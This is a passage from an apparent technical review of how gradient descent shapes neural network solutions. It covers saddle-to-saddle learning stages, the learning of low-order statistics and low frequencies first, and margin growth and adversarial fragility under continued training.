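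The number of directions that remain depends on the data. For n examples with d input features, the number of possible directions grows no faster than n^d, but Boursier and Flammarion note that it is usually far smaller. Earlier studies that followed training from start to finish mostly used datasets with only one or two directions.

Maennel and colleagues had already noticed that a perfect collapse would often leave too few neurons. If all the targets in a regression problem are positive and the inputs are small, every neuron that stays active ends up in the same direction, and the network can fit the data no better than a single neuron. Real initial weights are small but not infinitesimal, so some neurons still point in other directions when the loss begins to fall. The errors then change, which changes the function G, and those neurons can start to grow. Maennel and colleagues modelled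 this as a network that adds one neuron at a time and trains to convergence after each addition.

### Narrow solutions inside wide networks

This stage-by-stage growth is an example of saddle-to-saddle dynamics, in which training alternates between plateaus and quick drops in the loss. Zhang and colleagues, who define simplicity by the number of effective units, explain these dynamics for any layer that adds up the contributions of interchangeable units. In a convolutional network, the units are kernels, small filters that slide across the image. In an attention model, they are heads, which combine information from different positions in the input.

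| Network | Unit | What makes a unit redundant | Later solutions have |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Hidden neuron | Its weights are a linear combination of other neurons' weights | Higher rank |
| ReLU | Hidden neuron | Its weights are a positive multiple of another neuron's weights | More kinks |
| Convolutional | Kernel | As for linear or ReLU neurons, depending on the activation | More kernels |
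| Linear self-attention | Attention head | Its weights are zero | More heads |

Suppose a network with one hidden neuron is trained until its loss stops falling. Its gradient is then zero, though it may fit the data badly. A network with two hidden neurons computes the same function if both neurons copy the original neuron's incoming weights and split its outgoing weight between them, say 30% and 70%. The wider network's gradient is also zero, because the gradients for each copy are multiples of the original neuron's gradients, which were already zero.

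The narrow solution is therefore a resting point of the wider network. It is usually a saddle point, where the loss falls in some directions and rises in others, because the second neuron adds ways to reduce the loss. The same construction places the solutions of a two-neuron network inside a three-neuron network, and so on.

If two neurons have identical weights, they receive identical gradients and stay identical. In a ReLU network, neurons whose weights are positive multiples of one another stay that way, and a neuron whose weights are all zero stays at zero. Each of these relations defines an invariant manifold, a set of weights that gradient flow never leaves if it starts there. If 1,000 ReLU neurons all start as positive multiples of one another, the network can compute only what a single neuron could throughout training.

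With random initial weights, such relations hold only approximately. Near a saddle the gradient is tiny, so the loss plateaus while small deviations grow. If the deviations bring in just one new effective unit, the network leaves the saddle close to a manifold with one more effective unit. It follows this manifold, and the loss drops rapidly, until it approaches the best solution there. If that solution fits the data, training ends. Otherwise the solution is usually another saddle, and the process repeats.

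Zhang and colleagues observed these stages on real images when they trained two-layer linear and ReLU networks, each with 1,000 hidden neurons, to distinguish pairs of handwritten digits. The loss fell in two steps, and one more singular value of the first layer's weight matrix grew at each step. The third singular value stayed near zero, so the matrix had a rank of about one between the steps and about two at the end. The plateau between the steps was longer for 3 and 5 than for 0 and 1, which are easier to tell apart. According to the theory for the linear network, this plateau comes from a pattern in the data whose singular value is 1.38 for 3 and 5 and 3.90 for 0 and 1. The initial weights were about a millionth in size, far smaller than usual in practice.

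### Two causes of stages

The saddles and manifolds exist regardless of the data, but they do not explain why training would add only one or a few units at a time. That requires something to grow much faster than everything else during a plateau. Zhang and colleagues identify two ways this can happen.

A wide linear network starts out behaving like a narrow one because its weights grow faster along some patterns in the data than along others. While the weights are small, they grow like e^(st) along a pattern with singular value s, where t is the training time. If they start at size ε, then by the time they reach size 1 along the strongest pattern, they have reached only about ε^(1 − s₂/s₁) along the next. For the four animals and plants, whose two largest singular values are √7 and √3, this is about 0.09 if ε is 0.001 and 0.008 if ε is a millionth. All the neurons therefore turn towards the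 strongest pattern and together act like a single neuron.

In linear self-attention, a simplified form of attention, the stages come from differences between the units at initialization. A head's output depends on the product of two sets of its weights, called keys and queries, so it is quadratic in those weights. Larger units therefore grow disproportionately faster. The simplest equation of this kind is dw/dt = w². A unit that starts at 0.010 reaches 1 at time 99, when a unit that starts at 0.008 has reached only 0.038. If growth were proportional to size, the smaller unit would have reached 0.8 by the time the larger one reached 1. As a result, one head learns while the others stay near zero.

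The two causes lead to different predictions, which Zhang and colleagues confirmed in simulations. Adding heads to an attention model shortens the plateaus, because with more random starting values, the largest ones tend to be closer together. Adding neurons to a linear network has little effect, because its stages depend on the data. Making the singular values equal leaves a linear network with only its first plateau, but only shortens the plateaus in the attention model.

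Zhang and colleagues conjecture that differences between directions are the cause in ReLU networks, as in linear networks, because a ReLU is linear on either side of its kink. Early alignment fits this conjecture. In the symmetric XOR problem, the four extremes of G are equal, like equal singular values, and all four groups of neurons grow together. With Pinson's unequal clusters, the groups grew separately and the loss fell in four steps.

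### When the stages disappear

As in the example with animals and plants, larger initial weights shorten the plateaus because training no longer passes so close to the saddles. At intermediate scales, the network still learns roughly from simple to complex, but the stages are less distinct. With large random weights, learning is generally smooth. In an extreme form of this regime, called lazy training, the weights hardly change and the neurons do not align.

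The structure of the initial weights matters as well as their size. Zhang and colleagues also gave linear networks large initial weights that were close to low rank, and therefore close to an invariant manifold. The loss dropped immediately, but plateaus appeared later. When the initial rank was exactly what the task required, the loss fell smoothly to the end, even though the final weights were also low rank. A network may therefore have learned a simple structure even if its loss curve is smooth.

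Early alignment doesn't guarantee that a network learns in stages. Networks with tanh neurons align early because tanh is nearly linear around zero. But as the weights grow, tanh neurons that point in the same direction with different sizes no longer compute multiples of the same function, so they cannot merge into one. Zhang and colleagues expect that such networks do not generally move from saddle to saddle.

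Even where the stages appear, the theory covers only parts of the process. Zhang and colleagues prove that the saddles and manifolds exist, and they analyse how weights near zero begin to grow in two-layer networks. They use heuristic arguments and simulations to support the claim that training then follows a manifold to the next saddle, and they do not know how close to the manifold the weights must be. The proofs they cite for a complete training run cover diagonal linear networks, like the one in the two-weight example, and fully connected linear networks under special conditions, such as whitened inputs.

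### Deep networks

The construction of saddles and manifolds also works in deep networks, but the analysis of how training moves between them does not yet cover deep networks. In *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks*, Bantzis, Simon and Jacot (2025) study how a deep ReLU network leaves its first saddle, where all the weights are zero. They prove that along the fastest way out, the deeper layers are close to rank one, meaning that a single singular value dominates each weight matrix. Their lower bound on the ratio of the largest singular value to the next grows only with the fourth root of the layer's position, so doubling the bound takes a layer 16 times as deep.

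In practice the effect can be strong in much shallower networks. In a six-layer network trained on handwritten digits, a single singular value came to dominate every layer after the first escape, most clearly in layers four to six. A second one emerged towards the end of training.

The early layers can be more complex. Bantzis and colleagues placed eight points around a circle with alternating labels and trained a three-layer network on them. If every layer has rank one, the network can leave the saddle at a speed of at most 0.414, but a first layer of rank two allows a speed of 0.5. Wider networks were more likely to find the faster route, with its rank-two first layer.

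*Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (Kumar and Haupt, 2025) studies training after the first escape, near saddles where some neurons are active and the others have weights of zero. It proves that if training starts close enough to such a saddle, it stays nearby for a long time, while the inactive neurons remain small and their weights settle into a direction. Early alignment thus happens again at a later saddle, in response to the errors the active neurons leave. The proof requires a smooth activation function, so it doesn't cover the ordinary ReLU, which has a kink.

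In Kumar and Haupt's experiments, gradient descent then left the saddle, activated some new neurons and approached another saddle of the same kind. They based a training method, neuron pursuit, on this pattern. It starts with one neuron in each layer and repeatedly adds neurons and retrains. They have not proved that ordinary training behaves this way after it leaves a saddle, and they describe the full course of saddle-to-saddle dynamics, especially in deeper networks, as an open problem.

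## Low-order statistics and low frequencies are learned first

We can describe a network's progress through training by its number of effective units, or by which properties of the data its answers depend on. Image classifiers first use the average image of each class, then the way pairs of pixels vary together, and only later the relationships among larger sets of pixels. *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity* (Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt, 2023) calls this order the distributional simplicity bias. Spectral bias is a related tendency to fit the slowly varying part of a function before the rapidly varying part.

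### The answer that ignores the input

Many networks start by learning to give every input the same output. With squared error, the best such output is the average of the targets. In the example with four animals and plants, the linear network's first component outputs exactly this average. *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans* (Rubruck, Bauer and colleagues, 2024) shows that bias terms strengthen this tendency. A bias term is the constant that a neuron adds to its weighted sum, and is unrelated to implicit bias.

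A bias term acts like an extra input that always equals 1. Since all the items share this input, it strengthens the component they have in common. In the four-item network, bias terms in the hidden layer raise that component's singular value from √7 to √35, and the component reaches half strength at t = 0.60 instead of 1.49. The timing of the split between animals and plants does not change.

Similar inputs also push networks toward giving the same answer for every input early in training. This happened in convolutional networks without bias terms when they learned from handwritten digits, which overlap a good deal. It no longer happened when Rubruck and colleagues moved each class of digits to its own part of a larger image.

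They also had ten people spend three days learning which three plants belonged to each of eight planets. Some plants belonged to several planets, and early in training the participants tended to choose these common plants for the wrong planets too. Linear networks made the same mistake only if they had bias terms. A second group of 46 people, recruited online, showed the same pattern as the first. The experiment can't determine whether people do this because of something like a bias term or because the planets resemble one another.

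### Means, then covariances

Refinetti and colleagues derive the next stages for a single neuron that sorts inputs into two classes. They expand its gradient in powers of the weights, and each further term can bring in higher-order statistics of the data. The first term depends only on the difference between the class means, m, and turns the weights towards

w ∝ m

The next term adds the covariance matrix C, which records how much each feature varies within the classes and how pairs of features vary together. The weights then turn towards

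w ∝ C⁻¹m

This is Fisher's linear discriminant, a standard statistical classifier that gives less weight to noisy features. The next term that adds information depends on fourth-order statistics, which measure how four features vary together beyond what their pairwise relations explain.

Suppose the class means differ by 2 in one feature and by 1 in another. Within each class, the features vary independently, with variances of 4 and 0.25. The weights first turn towards (2, 1), favouring the feature with the larger difference. They then turn towards (0.5, 4), because the second feature is much less noisy. If both classes are Gaussian and equally common, accuracy rises from 73% to 87%, the best possible. In Refinetti and colleagues' example, each class filled a rectangle instead, and the fourth-order term moved the neuron's boundary closer to a perfect one.

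The neuron's boundary stays a straight line throughout training, so its function doesn't become more complex in shape, although it comes to depend on more complex statistics.

### Imitations of the training data

This derivation doesn't carry over even to two-layer networks, so Refinetti and colleagues tested larger networks experimentally. They made two imitations of the CIFAR-10 training set and took a third, generated by a diffusion model, from earlier work. They trained a ResNet-18 on each imitation from the same initial weights and compared its accuracy on real photographs with that of a network trained on the real images.

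| Imitation | What it reproduces | Matches real training for about |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise, fitted to each class | Means and covariances | 50 steps |
| Images from generative adversarial networks | Some higher-order statistics as well | 1,000 steps |
| Images from a diffusion model | Higher-order statistics more accurately | 2,000 steps |

For the first 50 steps, the network gained accuracy only from the means and covariances of the photographs. The same learning order appeared in a two-layer network, two other convolutional networks and a vision transformer. It also appeared in a ResNet pretrained on ImageNet, so unlike the clearest saddle-to-saddle stages, it doesn't require small random starting weights.

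The evidence is weaker for the order of the later stages. A distribution cannot have third-order structure without higher-order structure too, so the two more realistic imitations differ in overall quality rather than by exactly one order. They probably differ from the photographs even in their third-order statistics, yet training on them matched training on the photographs for much longer than training on the Gaussian images did. Refinetti and colleagues suggest that only part of the higher-order structure matters at that point.

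In another test, they merged the ten classes into two and imitated each merged class with either one Gaussian or five, one per original class. A small convolutional network trained on either version matched one trained on the real data at first, and the match lasted the same number of steps for both. Modeling the subgroups therefore gave no early advantage, which suggests that the network started using higher-order statistics before finer groups. By the end of training, the version with five Gaussians per merged class gave better accuracy.

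### Editing a dog towards a goldfish

*Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, by Belrose, Pope and colleagues, reverses this design by training networks on real images and testing them on artificial ones. One test uses images of one class, edited as little as possible to give them the low-order statistics of another. A Pekinese edited to match the pixel values of goldfish pictures is still recognisably a dog, but its fur looks reddish. A network that relies on low-order statistics should classify such an image as a goldfish.

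On CIFAR-10, a ConvNeXt V2 network assigned over 40% of the edited images to the target class after 1,024 training steps when the edit changed both means and covariances. Random guessing would assign 10% to that class, and a network that still recognised the original class would assign fewer.

A second test used images generated from low-order statistics alone. Accuracy peaked early on images that reproduced only the statistics of individual pixels, and later and higher on images that also reproduced covariances. On some datasets, networks early in training classified images made of independently drawn pixels better than real ones.

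Accuracy on the artificial images later declined, often to below chance. The decline was small for handwritten digits, where means and covariances are enough to produce recognisable images. Network size made little difference.

### From word frequencies to longer patterns

Belrose and colleagues prove that the frequencies of short token sequences play the same role in text as pixel averages do in images. A token is a word or part of a word, and an n-gram is a sequence of n tokens. Unigram frequencies measure how common each token is, and bigram frequencies measure how often one token follows another.

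They tested the Pythia language models, which have between 14 million and 12 billion parameters, on text generated from unigram or bigram frequencies alone. The loss reached a low point between steps 64 and 256, first on unigram text and then on bigram text. It rose until about step 1,024, then fell again. The second fall probably reflects in-context learning, the ability to pick up a pattern from earlier in the same passage. The largest model's predictions began to improve over the course of a passage at around the same stage of training.

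N-grams describe neighbouring tokens, but words can also interact at a distance. Rende, Gerace and colleagues (2024), in *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers*, built a generator that limits how many tokens can interact at once. With n layers of a simplified form of attention, it captures interactions among up to 2^(n−1) + 1 tokens, so two, four and six layers give limits of 3, 9 and 33. They used it to make imitations of a collection of children's stories. They then trained a four-layer BERT model on the real stories and measured its loss on the imitations:

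| Interactions in the imitation | Later course of the loss |
|---|---|
| Up to 3 tokens | Little change after about 10,000 steps |
| Up to 9 tokens | Little change after about 30,000 steps |
| Up to 33 tokens | Still falling at 100,000 steps |

The three curves were almost identical until about step 6,000. A small GPT model, trained to predict the next token, also stopped improving on the low-order imitations first, within 500 steps. The main weakness is that Rende and colleagues generated the text by starting from real stories and replacing tokens one at a time, so some of the original structure might have survived.

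*Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) extends the n-gram result to two alternatives to transformers, Mamba and RWKV. It compares 1,418 training snapshots across the three architectures. In all three, the models' predictions were most similar to word frequencies early on, then to two-word statistics, and so on up to five words. At the peak of the word-frequency stage, three simple measures (a word's frequency, its five-word statistics and its similarity in meaning to the context) explained 86% to 98% of the variation in the log-probabilities that the models gave to words. The Mamba and RWKV models were small, with under 170 million parameters, and trained for only 4,000 steps.

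### Low frequencies

Spectral bias concerns the function that the network has to fit. The theory is simplest for lazy training, where the weights of a very wide network hardly change. A fixed function K, called the kernel, then determines how the outputs f change. K(x, x′) measures how much correcting the output for input x′ also moves the output for input x. For squared error with targets y, gradient flow gives

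df(x)/dt = Σ K(x, x′)·(y(x′) − f(x′))

where the sum runs over the training inputs x′. The error can be split into patterns called eigenfunctions of K, each of which shrinks without changing shape. If λ is the eigenvalue of a pattern, its error after time t is e^(−λt) times its initial value.

An example with two neighbouring inputs shows why smooth patterns have larger eigenvalues. Suppose K is 1 between each input and itself and 0.9 between the two. If both outputs are too low by the same amount, correcting each output also raises the other, so λ = 1 + 0.9 = 1.9 and the error halves by t = 0.36. If one output is too low and the other too high by the same amount, the corrections nearly cancel, so λ = 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 and the error doesn't halve until t = 6.9. A smooth function has similar errors at neighbouring inputs, while a rapidly varying one often has opposite errors.

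These errors begin to shrink immediately, without the plateaus of a linear network with small initial weights. *Towards Understanding the Spectral Bias of Deep Learning* (Cao, Fang and colleagues, 2019) proves that very wide networks learn each eigenfunction at a rate set by its eigenvalue. For inputs spread evenly over a sphere, smoother functions are easier to learn. *The Convergence Rate of Neural Networks for Learned Functions of Different Frequencies* (2019) finds that learning time grows as the square of the frequency, so frequency 50 takes about 100 times as long as frequency 5. A two-layer network without bias terms is an exception because it cannot represent odd frequencies, including some low ones.

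Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2018), in *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, observed the same order in a six-layer ReLU network. They trained it on 200 points from a sum of ten sine waves with frequencies from 5 to 50. It learned the low frequencies first even when the highest-frequency wave was ten times as strong as the lowest. This is expected in the kernel approximation, because a wave's strength does not affect the fraction of its error that remains at any time.

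They also added noise, in the form of a wave, to the labels of handwritten digits. With high-frequency noise, the error against the true labels dipped early in training and then rose as the network fitted the noise. Low-frequency noise did more damage because the network learned it early. These results suggest why stopping training early can help when labels are noisy, provided the noise varies faster than the true pattern.

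*Spectral Bias in Practice* (Fridovich-Keil, Gontijo-Lopes and Roelofs, 2021) found spectral bias in modern image classifiers, but lower frequencies did not always go with higher accuracy. Changes that improved accuracy on CIFAR-10 tended to produce functions with higher frequencies overall and lower frequencies only near the examples of each class.

### Where the two orders differ

Low-order statistics and low frequencies coincide exactly for parity functions on random strings of 1s and −1s. The parity of k inputs has frequency k, as frequency is defined for such strings, and the two classes first differ in their statistics of order k. In general, statistical order and frequency can differ. The single neuron, for example, used means, then covariances, then fourth-order statistics, while the shape of its function stayed the same.

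The shape of the data also affects how easily networks learn high frequencies. Rahaman and colleagues placed inputs along a flower-shaped curve and found that networks learned them more easily when the flower had more petals. The network's inputs are positions in the plane, and a function that oscillates rapidly along a winding curve may vary slowly across the plane.

The frequency of a function also differs from frequency within an image. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) uses frequency within an image to measure simplicity bias in vision models. If every photograph of one class has the same faint, fine checkerboard over it, the checkerboard is a high-frequency pattern in the image. But because it changes the class mean, it can be detected by a weighted sum of the pixels, which is a slowly varying function.

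*A Fourier perspective on the learning dynamics of neural networks* (Ricci, Merger and Goldt, 2026) separates the order of statistics from image frequency. An image is a sum of waves, each with an amplitude (its strength) and a phase (its position). If patterns are equally likely to appear anywhere in the image, the amplitudes determine the correlations between pairs of pixels, and the phases affect only higher-order statistics. Edges, for instance, depend on how the waves line up.

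In one experiment, a two-layer network was trained to distinguish cotton from lace in small image patches, then tested on patches whose phases had been swapped between the classes. At first it did about equally well on normal and swapped patches, so it was relying on amplitudes. The swap reduced its performance only later in training. Waves of every frequency have both an amplitude and a phase, so learning amplitudes before phases is not simply learning low frequencies before high ones.

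How long the second stage takes depends on the data. When all waves are equally strong on average, a single neuron needs on the order of N³ examples to find a difference that lies only in the phases of N-pixel inputs. In natural images, low-frequency waves are much stronger, and Ricci and colleagues found that this speeds up learning from phases even when both classes have the same amplitudes. They partly derive this speed-up but state it as a conjecture.

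The position paper *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026) suggests that networks may learn low-order and low-frequency patterns first only because those patterns are the most common in their data. Nature, or the way people collect data, may favour them. This would fit the linear theory, in which the network learns the strongest component first. The sine-wave experiment is evidence against this as a complete explanation, because the network there learned weak low frequencies before strong high ones. In photographs and text, simple patterns are often also the common ones, so it is hard to tell whether networks learn them first because they are simple or because they are common.

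### Why early solutions do not always last

In the kernel approximation, the network keeps any pattern it has learned, because the error on that pattern only shrinks. By contrast, the single neuron replaces its first solution when it moves from (2, 1) to (0.5, 4). The image classifiers that stopped responding to low-order edits also changed how they used the early statistics.

Michaelov and colleagues found that language models' predictions moved away from word frequencies as training continued, especially in larger models. Yet even late in training, the models gave common words more probability than five-word statistics would justify. *The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) finds that a single direction in a model's internal representation encodes word frequencies. This direction emerges within the first few thousand steps in Pythia and remains in the released versions of Llama, Qwen, Gemma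 and Pythia. *Bigram Subnetworks* (2025) identifies parameters that are necessary and sufficient for a model's bigram predictions.

Rubruck and colleagues cite earlier work in which trained networks reverted to the constant answer on inputs unlike their training data, although they had long since stopped giving it on familiar inputs.

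## What continued training does to the solution

With squared error, training stops once the network fits its targets exactly, because the gradient is then zero, but a classifier trained with logistic loss has no such stopping point. Its loss on an example is ln(1 + e^(−m)), where m is the output multiplied by the label, which is +1 or −1. The classifier is correct whenever m is positive, but the loss keeps falling as m grows and never reaches zero. Even after the classifier gets every training example right, gradient descent can lower the loss further by making the weights larger.

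As the weights grow, they also turn towards the direction with the largest margin. The margin is how far the closest training example lies on the correct side of the decision boundary, after normalising for the size of the weights. Only the turning changes the classifier's answers, because scaling up a linear classifier leaves them the same.

### A slow turn

Take a linear classifier with output w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and two training examples, (2, 0) with label +1 and (0, −1) with label −1. The values of m are then 2w₁ and w₂. To keep the solution simple, let the loss be e^(−m), which is almost the same as logistic loss when m is large. Gradient flow gives

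dw₁/dt = 2e^(−2w₁) and dw₂/dt = e^(−w₂)

and, starting from (0, 0), the solution is

w₁ = ½ ln(1 + 4t) and w₂ = ln(1 + t)

| Time t | Loss | w₁ | w₂ | w₂/w₁ | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.65 |
| 100 | 0.012 | 3.00 | 4.62 | 1.54 | 0.84 |
| 10,000 | 0.00012 | 5.30 | 9.21 | 1.74 | 0.87 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0000012 | 7.60 | 13.82 | 1.82 | 0.88 |
| Limit | 0 | ∞ | ∞ | 2 | 0.89 |

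The weights initially move in the direction (2, 1) but end up in the direction (1, 2), even though the model classifies both examples correctly from the start. The first example has the larger input, so its m grows faster early on. But an example's gradient shrinks exponentially as its m grows, so the second example soon has more influence. In larger datasets, the gradient eventually comes almost entirely from the examples closest to the boundary, called support vectors.

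The turn is very slow. At t = 100, the ratio w₂/w₁ is 0.46 short of its limit. This gap halves by about t = 40,000 and halves again only after t passes 6 billion.

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that this happens for every dataset that a linear classifier can separate. The weights behave like

w(t) = ŵ·log t + ρ(t)

where ŵ is the shortest weight vector that gives every example an m of at least 1, here (½, 1). This vector points in the direction of largest margin. The remainder ρ(t) stays bounded for almost all datasets, so the direction approaches its limit at a rate of about 1/log t, while the loss falls like 1/t. The starting weights do not affect the limit, whereas with squared error they decided which solution the two-weight model reached.

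The theorem requires a small enough step size and a loss with an exponential tail. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Logistic Regression* (2023) extends the result to any constant step size, including steps so large that the loss oscillates at first. The tail matters more, since Nacson, Lee and Gunasekar (2018) show in *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that losses with heavier tails do not lead to the largest margin. They also show that increasing the step size as the gradient vanishes can improve the convergence rate to log(t)/√t. The optimiser matters too, as in a small example by Soudry and colleagues where momentum left the limit unchanged but Adam did not approach it. *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026) still describes such optimisers in terms of margins, but with other ways of measuring the size of the weights.

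### Rising loss and falling error

A large margin is one of the few kinds of simplicity with a direct link to generalisation. As Vardi notes, standard bounds guarantee low test error for linear classifiers with a large margin. Training past perfect training accuracy may therefore improve generalisation if the margin is still growing.

The loss on new data can give the opposite impression. If the largest-margin classifier gets even one validation example wrong, the loss on that example grows along with the weights, and the total validation loss eventually rises like log t. Soudry and colleagues trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 for 4,000 epochs and saw this divergence:

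| Epoch | 50 | 400 | 2,000 | 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight norm | 13.6 | 20.3 | 25.9 | 27.5 |
| Training error | 4% | 0.07% | 0% | 0% |
| Validation loss | 0.52 | 0.77 | 1.01 | 1.18 |
| Validation error | 12.4% | 9.1% | 8.92% | 8.9% |

The validation loss more than doubled while the validation error fell, so stopping training when the loss began to rise would have produced a worse classifier. The table is weaker evidence that a growing margin improves accuracy, because most of the improvement came while the network still misclassified some training examples, and the last 2,000 epochs lowered the error by only 0.02 percentage points.

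### Margins in deeper networks

A network is homogeneous if multiplying all its weights by any positive c multiplies its output by a fixed power of c. A ReLU network with L layers and no bias terms is homogeneous, with power L. Its predicted classes depend only on the direction of its weights θ, as in a linear classifier, so the natural measure is the normalised margin, which is the smallest m in the training set divided by ‖θ‖^L.

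Lyu and Li (2019) showed in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks* that once the loss falls below a threshold that guarantees perfect training accuracy, a smoothed version of the normalised margin never decreases under gradient flow. This smoothed margin rises whenever θ changes direction and does not fall when θ grows longer. The difference between it and the true margin shrinks to zero as the weights grow.

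The guarantee about where training ends is weaker than for linear classifiers. Lyu and Li consider the problem of making ‖θ‖ as small as possible while keeping every m at 1 or more, which is equivalent to maximising the normalised margin. They prove that the weights approach the direction of a Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) point of this problem. A KKT point satisfies the first-order conditions for an optimum, much as a point with zero gradient does in a problem without constraints. Only the best solution satisfies these conditions in a linear model, but other points can satisfy them in a network. Lyu and Li note that it is easy to construct cases where gradient descent misses the largest margin.

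The proof for ordinary gradient descent also requires a smooth network, which excludes ReLU, so for ReLU networks the result covers only gradient flow. The result does not cover bias terms, although the margin also grew in experiments with biases. On handwritten digits, a convolutional network trained at a constant learning rate reached a normalised margin of about 0.00018 after 10,000 epochs. Raising the learning rate as the loss fell brought the margin to about 0.0012 in the same number of epochs. Training at ordinary settings may therefore end far from the limit the theory describes.

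### One direction for many clusters

For a linear classifier, a larger margin means that an input has to change more before the answer changes. Lyu and Li found some of this benefit in networks too, where longer training made theirs more robust to small changes in the input. But a network's margin depends on the size of its weights, and the solution with the smallest weights can be fragile, for example when the data are clustered.

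Suppose the data form K tight clusters whose centres are at distance 1 from the origin and at right angles to one another. Each of the two classes contains half the clusters, and the labels identify only the class, not the cluster. We can choose coordinate axes through the centres, so the first centre is (1, 0, 0, …). With K = 100, a network could use 100 neurons, one for each cluster, or just two, each pointing in the average direction of a class.

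The two-neuron solution needs much smaller weights overall. In the margin problem, each neuron adds half the sum of its squared weights to the objective. When its incoming and outgoing weights are balanced, this amount equals its strength, the product of the outgoing weight and the length of the incoming weight vector. A neuron pointing in the average direction of 50 clusters responds to each centre with 1/√50 of its strength, so it needs a strength of √50 ≈ 7.1 to output 1 at every centre. Fifty separate neurons need a strength of 1 each, or 50 in total.

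Early alignment favours the average direction too, because a neuron's total response to its own class is 50/√50 ≈ 7.1 when it points that way and 1 when it points towards a single cluster. In the XOR problem, by contrast, the two clusters of each class lay on opposite sides of the origin, so no ReLU neuron without a bias could respond to both.

Both solutions classify every cluster correctly. To see how the merged one fails, start at the first centre, where its output is 1. Subtract a small amount δ from each of the 50 coordinates of the input's own class and add δ to each of the 50 coordinates of the other class. The output falls to

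1 − 50δ − 50δ = 1 − 100δ

and reaches zero at δ = 0.01. The total length of this change is √100 × 0.01 = 0.1, although the nearest centre of the other class is √2 ≈ 1.41 away. In general the critical length is 1/√K, which is also the largest margin any linear classifier through the origin can achieve on these centres. Inputs changed slightly in order to produce a wrong answer are called adversarial examples.

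Separating the clusters is not enough to prevent this. If each cluster has its own ordinary ReLU neuron without a bias, a small change to the input can slightly activate all 50 neurons of the other class, and their contributions add up. The neurons also have to respond very little to weak inputs. Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, achieve this by raising the ReLU's output to a power p, with an adjustment for the length of the weight vector. With p = 3, an input of 0.1 produces a response of only 0.001.

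| Classifier for 100 clusters | Smallest change that flips it |
|---|---|
| One ReLU neuron per class, in the average direction | 1/√100 = 0.10 |
| One ReLU neuron per cluster, no bias | 1/√51 ≈ 0.14 |
| One neuron per cluster with p = 2 or more | √2/2 ≈ 0.71 |

The last value is half the distance between two centres regardless of the number of clusters, so no classifier could do better for every cluster. Min and Vidal prove the first and last results for clusters with some random spread, if the spread is small or the input has many dimensions compared with K² log K.

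### Does training reach the fragile solution?

These calculations compare classifiers built by hand, while *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) covers trained two-layer ReLU networks with biases. It proves that, on clustered data, every KKT point of the margin problem classifies new examples well. It also proves that changing the input by a distance on the order of 1/√K flips the network's answer on most of these examples, when the centres are at distance 1 from the origin. The result holds for any width and any starting weights, as long as gradient flow reaches a low enough training loss. The earlier *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (2022) had shown such fragility only at the training points.

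A robust network of the same kind exists. It has one neuron per cluster, and each neuron has a negative bias that keeps it inactive on the other clusters. When the clusters are tight, even copying the label of the nearest training example is far more robust than the trained network.

The fragile direction is the sum of one class's centres minus the sum of the other's. It is the same for every KKT point and, apart from its sign, for every input. This matches observations that one change can make a real network misclassify many different images, and that a change designed for one network often works on another.

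Frei and colleagues' conditions are fairly restrictive:

- The centres must be nearly at right angles, and there cannot be too many of them. With random centres in d dimensions and clusters about as wide as their distance from the origin, the theorem allows only about √d clusters.
- Each class must contain a fixed share of the clusters, and the training set must include examples from all of them.
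- The result gives only the order of magnitude of the change, so it has force only when K is large.

Under these conditions a linear classifier can separate the classes, so the networks end up with much the same weakness as one. Frei and colleagues conjecture that the result also holds with more clusters, where no linear classifier would work.

Their theorem does not establish which function the network learns. Min and Vidal conjectured that, from small initial weights, an ordinary ReLU network learns the two class averages, while a network with p = 3 learns the individual clusters. The weights each solution needs support this conjecture. With p = 3, a single neuron in the average direction of 50 clusters would need a strength of about 354, so 50 separate neurons, with a total strength of 50, now need less. In experiments with ten clusters and 2,000 neurons, the neurons with large weights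 aligned as predicted in both networks.

In *Feature Averaging*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) proved the ReLU half of the conjecture for networks in which only the first layer is trained. In these networks, each neuron's weights approach a nearly equal mixture of the centres in its class. They analyse gradient descent over a finite time, which matters because convergence to a KKT point can be as slow as 1/log t. In *Gradient Flow Provably Learns Robust Classifiers for Orthonormal GMMs*, Min and Vidal (2025) proved that gradient flow on a network with the modified activation finds an optimally robust classifier.

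More detailed labels also prevent the merging, so the fragile solution results partly from which distinctions the labels require. Li and colleagues prove that if a ReLU network learns to classify the individual clusters, combining its outputs into the original two classes gives a classifier with the best possible order of robustness. In their experiments on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, finer labels also improved robustness.

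Evidence that real networks are fragile for this reason is less direct. Min and Vidal trained networks to distinguish even digits from odd ones, so that each digit was an unlabelled cluster. Higher values of p made the networks more robust, but their neurons did not learn individual digits. Higher values also improved robustness when the task was to name the digit, which left no hidden clusters. The modified activation must therefore help in some way that the cluster theory does not capture.

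### Features that fade late in training

Continued training can also change which of a network's features are available for other tasks. In the XOR-like problem, nearly all the neurons turn towards four directions while the weights are small. Tsoy and Konstantinov show that, under one assumption, the direction of the full weight vector then approaches that of a network containing only those four features as training time goes to infinity. The four main groups of neurons grow without limit, so the share of all the others falls to zero even if they don't shrink.

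The assumption is that training a network with exactly four neurons, one in each direction, makes their sizes equal and leaves them pointing along the axes. Tsoy and Konstantinov prove that this arrangement is a local maximum of the margin, but not that training always reaches it. In a simulation, four neurons whose starting sizes ranged from 0.0000001 to 0.0001 ended up almost equal in size.

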